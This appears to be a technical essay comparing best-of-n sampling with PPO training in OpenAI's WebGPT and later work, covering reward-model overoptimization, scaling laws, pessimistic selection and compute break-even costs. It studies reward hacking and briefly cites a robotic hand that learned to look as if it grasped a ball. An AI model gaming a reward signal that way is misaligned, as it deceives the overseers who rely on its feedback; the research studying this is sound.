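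A direct test of whether hindsight about the web matters would separate browsing from answering. Researchers could let the BC model browse once, sample 64 answers from the same passages, and compare the best one with the best answer from 64 separate browsing episodes. If the separate episodes were barely better, hindsight would matter little. OpenAI could already sample repeatedly from the same passages, since its PPO training generated 16 answers from each set.

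### A reward model that had seen few PPO answers

Nakano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been more resistant to overoptimization by best-of-n than by PPO, because few of its training answers came from PPO. Labelers had often judged the kind of answer that best-of-64 selects from BC samples, but PPO may produce answers of a kind they had judged less often.

A remark elsewhere in the WebGPT paper supports this explanation. The researchers found that their validation reward model predicted human preference well as long as they were not optimizing with reinforcement learning. If that qualification reflects what they observed, PPO answers were getting scores that people didn't agree with.

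However, in the summarization project, and roughly in later synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO and best-of-n outputs with the same reward were similar in quality. If PPO were especially good at exploiting errors in reward models, its outputs should have been clearly worse.

Best-of-n can also overoptimize a reward model. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 244 responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model and used various reward models to select the best. They then scored the selected responses with a separate reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's preference data. For the conventional reward models, these scores began to fall once the KL divergence passed about 3 nats, or roughly 54 samples. WebGPT's best-of-64 is just beyond that point, but its gains held up with human judges. This suggests that OpenAI's reward model was fairly robust, at least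 on the kind of answers it was trained on.

The obvious experiment is to collect new comparisons that include many PPO answers, retrain the reward model and run both methods again. If PPO then did as well as best-of-n, the makeup of the training data was the cause of the gap. Menick and colleagues did something close to this. They repeatedly collected ratings of answers from their best current models and retrained on the growing dataset, completing the full cycle four times for short answers and twice more for long ones. A single reinforcement-learning answer still lost to the best of 64, which suggests that fresh data alone wouldn't have closed the gap in WebGPT.

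Researchers could test this without retraining by pairing PPO answers with best-of-n answers that have the same reward-model score and asking people which they prefer. If people consistently chose the best-of-n answers, the reward model would be overrating the PPO answers.

### The need for tuning

The last of the four explanations is that PPO requires hyperparameter tuning and best-of-n doesn't. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A PPO model with poor settings will perform worse than best-of-n even if PPO is the better method.

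OpenAI's researchers found that most PPO settings did not need tuning and that the step size usually mattered most. But they used human evaluations sparingly and compared only a couple of KL limits for the largest model, so a better limit may have existed. Careful tuning of the BC model had already closed much of its original gap with PPO, which showed them how much tuning can matter.

AlpacaFarm shows how much PPO's results can depend on training details. Dubois and colleagues found that a standard step in the PPO code they started from, rescaling the training signal separately for each small batch, made training unstable, so they rescaled it over a larger batch. Starting the value function from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the supervised model. They used a KL penalty ten times as strong with human comparisons as with simulated ones. Performance usually peaked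 after 40 to 80 of the 390 planned steps, and training to the end would have produced a worse model. This tuning may partly explain why PPO won there.

Later authors describe the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues list PPO's dependence on the reward model, its sensitivity to the KL penalty and its heavy computational demands among its main limitations. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) observes that reproducing PPO's published successes takes more effort and computing power than open-source developers can usually supply. One reason is that training must keep four models in memory: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the fixed reference model.

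Best-of-n still needs some tuning, because n and the sampling temperature both affect the result. AlpacaFarm used a temperature of 1.0 for best-of-n, to give the reward model more varied samples to choose from, and 0.7 for the other methods. But changing n or the temperature only requires new samples, while testing a new PPO setting usually requires another training run.

Researchers could measure how much tuning matters by giving each method the same tuning budget and reporting the best result at several budgets. If PPO kept improving as the budget grew while best-of-64 leveled off, OpenAI's 58% would reflect the limits of its hyperparameter search more than the limits of PPO. Such a study would take a lot of compute at 175 billion parameters, where even the original project could compare only a few versions. A small model would need much less compute, but the answer might differ, as the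 contrast between WebGPT and AlpacaFarm suggests.

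## Noticing when the reward model has been optimized too far

The summarization project showed that the reward model's score is a poor guide to when to stop a PPO run. The researchers trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. As the penalty was relaxed, human preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually, higher predicted preference corresponded to lower actual preference.

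Best-of-n is easier to monitor than PPO because its KL divergence can be calculated from n, and one batch of samples is enough to estimate the score at every n up to the batch size. A team that samples 1,000 answers to each question can use the estimator from the WebGPT paper to plot a held-out reward model's average score for every n up to 1,000, and look for the point where the score starts to fall.

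The drawback of best-of-n is that it covers only a small range of divergences. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-64 reaches only 3.17 nats. If the reward model is good, the decline may appear only at values of n too large to run in practice.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

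Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project on training models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

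The paper's appendix shows what best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

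By n = 100, the proxy scored a tornado above the right answer, a sponge. The gold model correctly scored the tornado lower, but it later scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes errors too. Scores for a single question vary this way, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

Those averages fit two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Then

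$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of α and β depend on both the method and the proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β measures how strongly it hurts later. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for PPO.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence, which takes about 1,400 samples. Best-of-64 already achieves 1.15. Best-of-60,000 achieves 1.16, a gain of only 0.01 for nearly a thousand times the compute.

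Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. They did not test the PPO formula as strictly, and it probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

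Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimizing against them backfired less. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but four passes over the same comparisons did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

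WebGPT's 16,000 training comparisons are well above the threshold of 2,000, though human labels are noisier than the gold model's. Gao and colleagues also mention visually similar results in WebGPT's browsing environment, but they don't publish those curves.

### What the curves imply for PPO and best-of-n

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while the true reward was rising and after it began to fall, because each update builds on the last. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

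KL divergence can't show whether PPO or best-of-n has optimized harder. Suppose a policy begins 1% of its answers with "Well," and training makes all of them begin that way but changes nothing else. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than the 3.17 nats from best-of-64, yet the answers are no better or worse. A small change that exploits the reward model's weaknesses could do far more damage with a smaller divergence. So WebGPT's PPO model, which stopped at about 12 nats, wasn't necessarily closer to overoptimization than best-of-64.

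The proxy score is a better common scale because both methods try to raise it. On that scale the methods look much more alike, but PPO reaches a higher peak.

This peak limits what one can conclude from WebGPT, where best-of-64 beat PPO. In the synthetic experiments, a single answer from a PPO policy stopped at its peak scored higher than best-of-n at its best n. WebGPT's ranking therefore holds for one value of n and one stopping point, and a better-timed PPO run might have reversed it. But Gao and colleagues could see the gold score at every step, so they knew exactly where the peak was. The WebGPT team had only occasional human evaluations and a held-out reward model that became unreliable under reinforcement learning, so it would have had more trouble finding the right point to stop PPO.

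In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. It worked much like early stopping, keeping the policy closer to its starting point but giving no higher gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How much of the gain survives errors in the score

Random errors inflate the winning score, and a formula gives the share of the gain that is real. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. For an answer that scores s, the expected true quality is

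$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so on average 80% of an answer's lead in score reflects true quality. Scores have a standard deviation of about 1.12, and the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The selected answer therefore scores about 2.6 points above average, of which about 2.1 reflect better quality. With a perfect reward model, the gain in quality would be about 2.3 points.

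If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, only 20% of the lead is real. The selected answer leads the average score by 5.1 points but is only about 1.0 better than the average answer. The score gain is twice what it was with the more accurate reward model, and the quality gain is half.

More selection still helps in both cases, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

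Rare but very large errors have the same effect. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that one answer in 1,000, of only average quality, has some feature that makes it score above all the others. Best-of-64 returns such an answer 6% of the time, and its average gain is still about 2.2 standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time, which cuts the gain to about 1.2. Best-of-4,000 returns one 98% of the time, and almost none of the gain is left.

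*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed (extreme errors are very rare), relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than the starting model.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a more favorable case, in which answers are either right or wrong. Even when scores are heavy-tailed, best-of-n can keep improving as long as right answers dominate the highest scores. The result therefore depends on which answers score highest, and a reward model's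 average accuracy is a poor measure of that.

### A budget that grows with the data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

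$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The bound comes from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality. A policy that may move K nats from its starting point can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K responses. The best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so the gain in quality is at most √(2K) standard deviations.

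The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has learned nothing about any others. At best, it can find the best of those 2M, for a gain of about √(2 log 2M). If only a fraction p of the responses is relevant to a given question, 2pM replaces 2M. Whichever limit is smaller applies, so K should be about log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger K risks overoptimization.

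Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

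The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. But the study imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of samples instead of training a policy, and it used no human labels. The theory also assumes that the policy learns nothing from comparisons about responses outside the dataset, while real reward models are useful because they can score new responses. The good fit is therefore somewhat surprising, and it supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation behind it.

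For WebGPT, log 16,000 is about 9.7 nats. Best-of-64's 3.17 nats are within that budget unless p is very small, but PPO's 12 nats exceed it even if p is 1. This weakly supports the suspicion that the PPO model was overoptimized. The support is weak because the law leaves out constant factors and much of PPO's divergence may have come from changes that didn't affect quality.

If the amount of data is the limit, collecting more increases the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 16,000 to 160,000 comparisons would increase it by about 11%.

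### When best-of-n falls short, and how pessimism helps

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far the average true reward of best-of-n can fall below that of an ideal policy. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers from the starting model. Let C measure coverage: how much more likely the ideal policy makes its answers than the starting model does, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

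$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to N times as likely as before. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on rare answers, selection can multiply the average squared error by N, and so the typical error by √N.

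If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.4 at N = 64 and 1 at N = 400, where the guarantee no longer rules anything out. These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues show that some problems come close to them. They also show that best-of-n with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when the ideal policy makes no answer vastly more likely than the starting model does. Without that condition, there may be no N that works well enough.

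The difficulty is that N sets both how many answers the system can choose from and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two with InferenceTimePessimism, which uses true rejection sampling and accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. This spreads the probability that best-of-n would give to the top answer across many high-scoring ones. A setting β caps how much more likely any answer can become. Extra samples can't raise that cap, so a rare overrated answer can't dominate the output as N grows.

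The researchers tested the pessimistic method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with 8,192 samples per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Replacing the reward model made far more difference than changing the selection rule. The comparison favored the pessimistic method, since the researchers picked the best β but fixed N, the number of samples, at a very high value.

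Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from each answer's score in proportion to the network's error on that answer.

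On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while with the penalty it fell only to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer reached 22.1%, so using the reward model made results worse on those tasks.

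Combining the scores of several reward models can also limit overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models, and in some runs made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither rule led to overoptimization with best-of-n up to n = 12,500. A plain average did when the labels were noisy, because one model that scores an answer far too high can still raise the average. With PPO, preventing overoptimization also required a small KL penalty.

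*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself by training it to give lower scores to the answers it would select by best-of-n, while still predicting the human comparisons. On the Reddit summarization data, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO trained against the new reward model without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well, so a large divergence doesn't prove overoptimization.

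### Checks during development

The easiest check is a held-out reward model like WebGPT's. If its score levels off while the original reward model's score keeps rising, further optimization is mostly exploiting errors. Starting the two from different pretrained models should make them less likely to share mistakes. Even if they agree, that is only weak evidence that PPO hasn't gone too far, given WebGPT's results.

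People should therefore compare answers at several values of n, or at several checkpoints of a PPO run. Comparing neighboring settings directly works best. If labelers choose best-of-64 over best-of-16 less than half the time, the additional selection is doing harm. At WebGPT's ten minutes each, 400 comparisons take about 67 hours and give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline but not a small gain, such as the win rate of about 54% that WebGPT's overall improvement suggests for best-of-64.

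Some of the judges should be new to the project, because the original labelers may repeat their mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out errors in the labels. As an example of such errors, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

A team can set its KL budget based on how much comparison data it has. Since nobody knows p in advance, the team can first find the n at which quality peaks with its current comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' rule then implies that ten times as many comparisons allow another 2.3 nats, or about ten times as large an n. The limit for PPO has to be measured separately, because its nats aren't comparable with those of best-of-n.

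When a check shows a decline, a team can reduce n or stop PPO earlier. It can also collect comparisons of the optimized policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. If a PPO policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts a gold score higher by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. They didn't test either assumption over repeated rounds.

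## Working out whether to pay for training or for sampling

PPO and best-of-n both require collecting comparisons and training a reward model first. In WebGPT, the comparisons used for both methods took about 3,600 hours of labeling. This work is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice.

PPO requires a large amount of compute once, before deployment. The trained policy is the same size as the BC model and writes one answer per question, so serving it takes no more compute than serving the BC model, and the reward model is no longer needed. Best-of-n needs no further policy training, but it has to generate and score n answers for every question.

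### The break-even point

Let C be the cost of PPO training, g the cost of generating one answer and s the cost of scoring one. Best-of-n costs n(g + s) per question and the PPO policy costs g, so PPO becomes cheaper once the service has answered

$$M = \frac{C}{n(g+s) - g}$$

questions.

OpenAI did not publish how much compute WebGPT's PPO training used, but it did for InstructGPT, which also used GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 60 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's PPO training. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second for a day, so the total is about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is under 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-3's original training, and about 12 times the 4.9 used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning.

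A language model does roughly 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A 300-token answer from a 175-billion-parameter model therefore takes 2 × 175 billion × 300, or about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. If the reward model is the same size, as in WebGPT, scoring the answer takes about the same amount. Best-of-64 uses 1.34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question, which is 1.33 × 10¹⁶ more than a single answer. Dividing the training compute by this difference gives a break-even point of about 390,000 answers.

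InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute. With a scorer of that size, best-of-64 takes about half as much compute, and PPO must generate 760,000 answers before the compute it saves on sampling equals the compute used to train it.

Browsing greatly increases the compute needed for each sample. WebGPT's best-of-64 model uses roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs per question, according to Nakano and colleagues' graph of the trade-off between model size and number of samples. At that rate, the compute used to train InstructGPT would cover only about 52,000 questions. WebGPT's PPO training probably used more compute per episode than InstructGPT's because the policy also had to browse during training, and more training compute would raise the break-even number of questions.

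These illustrative figures all assume that one PPO answer is as good as the best of 64. This is false for WebGPT, where PPO improved answers only about as much as choosing the best of four, by the earlier rough estimate. A user satisfied with PPO's quality could therefore get it from best-of-4, so n should be 4 in the formula.

| Alternative to PPO | Extra FLOPs per question | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
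| Best-of-64, 300 tokens, 175-billion-parameter scorer | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 390,000 |
| Best-of-64, 300 tokens, 6-billion-parameter scorer | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 760,000 |
| Best-of-64 with browsing | about 10¹⁷ | about 52,000 |
| Best-of-4, 300 tokens, 175-billion-parameter scorer | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Best-of-4 with browsing | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 million |

Changing n from 64 to 4 raises the break-even point almost twentyfold, a much larger effect than that of the scorer's size. The most important number to measure is therefore how many samples it takes to match one PPO answer. A single answer from WebGPT's PPO model can't match the quality of its best-of-64, however many questions the service answers.

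The length of the output also matters, because shorter samples take less compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, or 27.6 million GPU-seconds, to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with PPO. Their summaries had fewer than 48 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that writing and scoring one summary takes a tenth of a GPU-second. Best-of-64 then adds about 6.3 GPU-seconds per summary, so a service could produce about 4.4 million summaries before the extra sampling used as much compute as the PPO training.

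Training can also be made to take less compute. In a test by *sGPO* (2026), *DAPO*-style reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model took 22.3 exaFLOPs (22.3 × 10¹⁸ operations), and sGPO's method cut this to 7.3. The method first samples answers to each training question to see how hard it is, which takes another 1.6 exaFLOPs. It then drops questions that the model always or never gets right and draws fewer answers to the easier ones that remain. With the initial sampling included, total training compute falls by 60%, and so does the break-even point. But the method needs a program that can check each answer, which WebGPT's task doesn't have.

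### What the formula leaves out

The training cost in the formula covers one successful run. If a team needs five runs to find a good step size and KL limit, its training cost and break-even point are both five times as high. The team also has to pay researchers to plan the runs and inspect the results, and best-of-n needs much less of this work.

Best-of-n can also make users wait longer, though not 64 times as long, because the 64 attempts can run at the same time. The service can't return the highest-scoring answer until the last attempt has finished. If 5% of browsing episodes take more than two minutes, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 will. The service could drop slow attempts, but it still couldn't show users an answer while the model is writing it, as chatbots usually do. It also needs enough hardware to run 64 attempts at once for every user at the busiest time of day.

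Best-of-n makes it easy to change the reward model. Suppose labelers discover that the reward model overrates answers with many citations. A team using best-of-n can install a corrected reward model the same day, but a team using PPO has to train the policy again because its weights were optimized for the old one. Each PPO run must therefore break even before the next one replaces it. At 10,000 answers a day, reaching 390,000 takes 39 days, so a team that retrains every month would never break even.

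A service can also vary n by question, using 64 samples for a difficult medical question and one for a request to define a word.

*TRACER* (2026) does a similar calculation in dollars. Its method uses reinforcement learning to reduce how much tool output an agent keeps in context. Training used $2,800 of paid model access. The method cuts an average session from 85,000 tokens to about 46,000, which saves about 12 cents at $3 per million tokens. With 1,000 sessions a day, the training pays for itself in 24 days. If tokens cost about $1.70 per million, it takes six weeks.

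The paper lists what this estimate excludes, including waiting time, retries, maintenance and changes in the kinds of requests users make. It also assigns no monetary value to changes in how often the agent succeeds. This omission would matter a great deal for WebGPT, where PPO and best-of-64 differ in quality as well as cost. If the improvement in an answer is worth more to the user than the compute for 63 extra attempts, best-of-64 is the better choice even far beyond the break-even point.

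### A measured exchange rate for images

Bhatnagar measured both cost and quality in the image-generation experiment described earlier. The model trained by reinforcement learning got 68.0% of the 398 test prompts right with a single image per prompt, and the base model got 41.2%.

With a picker that never misses a correct image, the base model needed 7.5 images (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match one from the trained model. If such a picker exists, n in the break-even formula is 7.5.

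The practical picker was a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which answered a yes-or-no question about whether each image showed what the prompt described. With 16 images to choose from, it picked a correct one for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 points below the trained model. With 32 images, this rose only to 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often chose a wrong image when a correct one was available.

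Sampling did much better on prompts that didn't mention position. For these, a person picking the best of the base model's images needed only about three to match one image from the trained model. When prompts asked for exact numbers of two different objects, best-of-16 beat the trained model by 18 points in a human check. This may be because the trained model had been trained to count only one kind of object at a time, but Bhatnagar didn't test this.

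Some prompts were almost impossible to solve by sampling. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 attempts, 13 of which asked for a position. The base model solved three that the trained model missed. It also solved 10 of the 20 when given 1,024 attempts at each, which is about half an hour of GPU time per prompt. Most of the other 10 combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

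One image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU, and the picker adds only 0.04 seconds. Best-of-16 therefore takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, about 27 seconds more than a single image. At that rate, it takes about 134,000 prompts to recover every 1,000 GPU-hours of training. The owner of the training code says the actual run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the figure to 267,000 prompts. A newer training method reportedly reaches the same benchmark score in about 90 hours on a faster GPU. Even if each of those hours counts as three on an A100, training would break even after 36,000 prompts.

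Sampling can also be made to use less compute. An image generator refines each image over many steps, so it can stop all 16 images partway and finish only those the picker selects from previews. One such setting matched full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute, which would roughly double the break-even point. But Bhatnagar identified this setting after seeing the test results. The setting fixed in advance used even less compute, but the share of prompts it got right was 7.2 points lower.

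The figure of 134,000 is based on the assumption that best-of-16 is as accurate as the trained model, but the trained model is more accurate. A service whose users often ask for objects in particular positions should therefore train sooner than the figure suggests. If users rarely ask for positions, a few samples may be enough, and training takes longer to pay for itself.

### What carries over to text

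The formula applies to text without changes, but the exchange rate and the break-even point don't carry over. Images from one generator all take about the same time to produce, while a written answer can be one sentence or the result of 100 browsing actions. The image model also learned from a program that detects objects and colors, whereas WebGPT learned from which of two answers people found more useful. There is no reason to expect 7.5 samples to be the right number for WebGPT.

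*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurements for text. It compares language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests with checkable answers. Its main measure counts a question as solved if any sampled answer is right, which assumes a selector that always picks a right answer when there is one.

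One experiment covered 24 sampling settings for a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. With up to four answers each, the base model didn't catch up with the trained model at any setting. With 16 answers each, it matched or beat the trained model at 13 of the 24. The base model was solving many of the same problems, but less often.

Sun and colleagues also estimated how many base-model answers match a given number from the trained model:

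$$N_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha\, N_{\text{RL}}^{\beta}$$

Here α is the exchange rate for a single answer, and β determines how that rate changes as the trained model draws more answers. For the science and instruction-following tests, β was about 1, so the exchange rate stayed constant. For the 500 mathematics problems, β was about 0.6, so 16 answers from the trained model were worth only about five times as many base-model answers as a single one. In mathematics, α varied threefold among the seven models studied. The relationship was also unreliable on harder competition problems when more samples were allowed. A team therefore has to measure the exchange rate for its own model.

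*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined 20 ways of training language models with rewards for correct final answers. On physics problems, training mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, and hardly increased the number of problems they could ever solve. Some models also improved because they finished more of their answers within the length limit. When a trained model solved a problem more often than its base model did, the decisive step usually appeared in the base model's answers too.

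These results suggest that repeated sampling can replace much of what reinforcement learning adds on reasoning problems, if there is a way to identify the right answer. Identifying it is easy when a program can check the answer, but much harder for WebGPT's questions, where two labelers often disagree.

Bhatnagar found that whether sampling matches training can depend on the accuracy of the picker, the method used to select the best sample. For prompts that asked for an image containing certain words, software that reads text from images was an accurate picker, and the base model needed 5.6 samples to match a model trained for this task. The detector-based reward used to train the main image model was a poor picker. On prompts with objects the detector could recognize, best-of-16 with this reward got 43.2% right, while a single image from the model trained on that reward got 54.6%.

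A reward can be too inaccurate for choosing among 16 samples and still be useful for training. One likely reason is that selection depends on a single comparison of scores, so one overrated image can spoil the result. Training combines scores from many images, so random errors partly cancel out. This fits AlpacaFarm, where PPO did better than best-of-n with noisy human comparisons and worse with GPT-4's more consistent ones. Combining scores doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, which PPO will learn. The image result may also overstate the difference, because one of the two automatic judges resembled the training reward and favored the trained model.

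### Making the choice

A team can start by drawing 16 or 64 answers from its BC model to each of about 100 typical questions and having people look for a good one. If people rarely find one, no scorer can fix that, and the team needs to change the model. PPO may help, but it also learns from the policy's own attempts and has little to reinforce if none are good. Better demonstrations or a larger model may be a safer choice.

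If the samples include good answers, the team can next measure how often the reward model chooses one. Judges can compare its choices with single answers from the BC model and, if the team can afford a short PPO run, with single answers from that policy. Repeating this at several values of n gives the exchange rate, which the team can put into the formula with its own costs.

| What the team finds | Sensible choice |
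|---|---|
| Good answers are rare even among 64 samples | Improve the demonstrations or the model; try PPO if some attempts succeed |
| Good answers occur, but the reward model often misses them | Collect better comparisons; a short PPO run is still worth testing |
| The reward model finds them, and the service will answer fewer questions than the break-even number | Best-of-n |
| The reward model finds them, and the service will answer many more | PPO, if one answer is good enough |

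The number of questions should include only those expected before the team replaces the policy or the reward model. A research project that needs a few thousand answers is far below every break-even point calculated here, so best-of-n is the natural choice. A public service that receives a million questions a day would pass most of the break-even points within a day and the highest within about a week. If such a service needs better answers than PPO alone can give, it could also train the policy on answers selected by best-of-n, which avoids generating n samples for every question.

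## Choosing a training method for instruction following

While OpenAI developed WebGPT, it was already answering many requests through its API, which let other companies' software send prompts to GPT-3. GPT-3 often continued the text of a prompt when the customer wanted it to carry out an instruction. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models to fix this.

The InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, three months after the WebGPT paper, and its main models use PPO. The two projects overlapped, and neither paper describes OpenAI choosing PPO for InstructGPT after comparing two methods on WebGPT.

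### Two projects at once

OpenAI released the first InstructGPT model in early 2021, most of a year before the WebGPT paper. According to Ouyang and colleagues, it was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model. Labelers had to write the prompts as well as the responses, because GPT-3's users rarely sent it plain instructions. After the release, people tried the model on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models, and most of the prompts used to train later versions came from them.

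WebGPT used one of these early models, an instruction-following model from the API, to answer ELI5 questions. WebGPT's demonstrators and models then fact-checked each claim in the answers, which produced 67 demonstrations and 185 comparisons, about 1% of each dataset. This contribution from InstructGPT to WebGPT is small, but it is the clearest case in either paper of one project using the other's work.

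The projects also shared people. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Xu Jiang, three of InstructGPT's primary authors, advised the WebGPT team throughout, and Wu and Jiang made key contributions to its code. Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, two of WebGPT's four leaders, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The WebGPT paper thanks six more InstructGPT authors, including Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the InstructGPT team. The InstructGPT paper thanks seven more WebGPT authors. Given this overlap, the InstructGPT team almost certainly knew that best-of-64 had beaten PPO.

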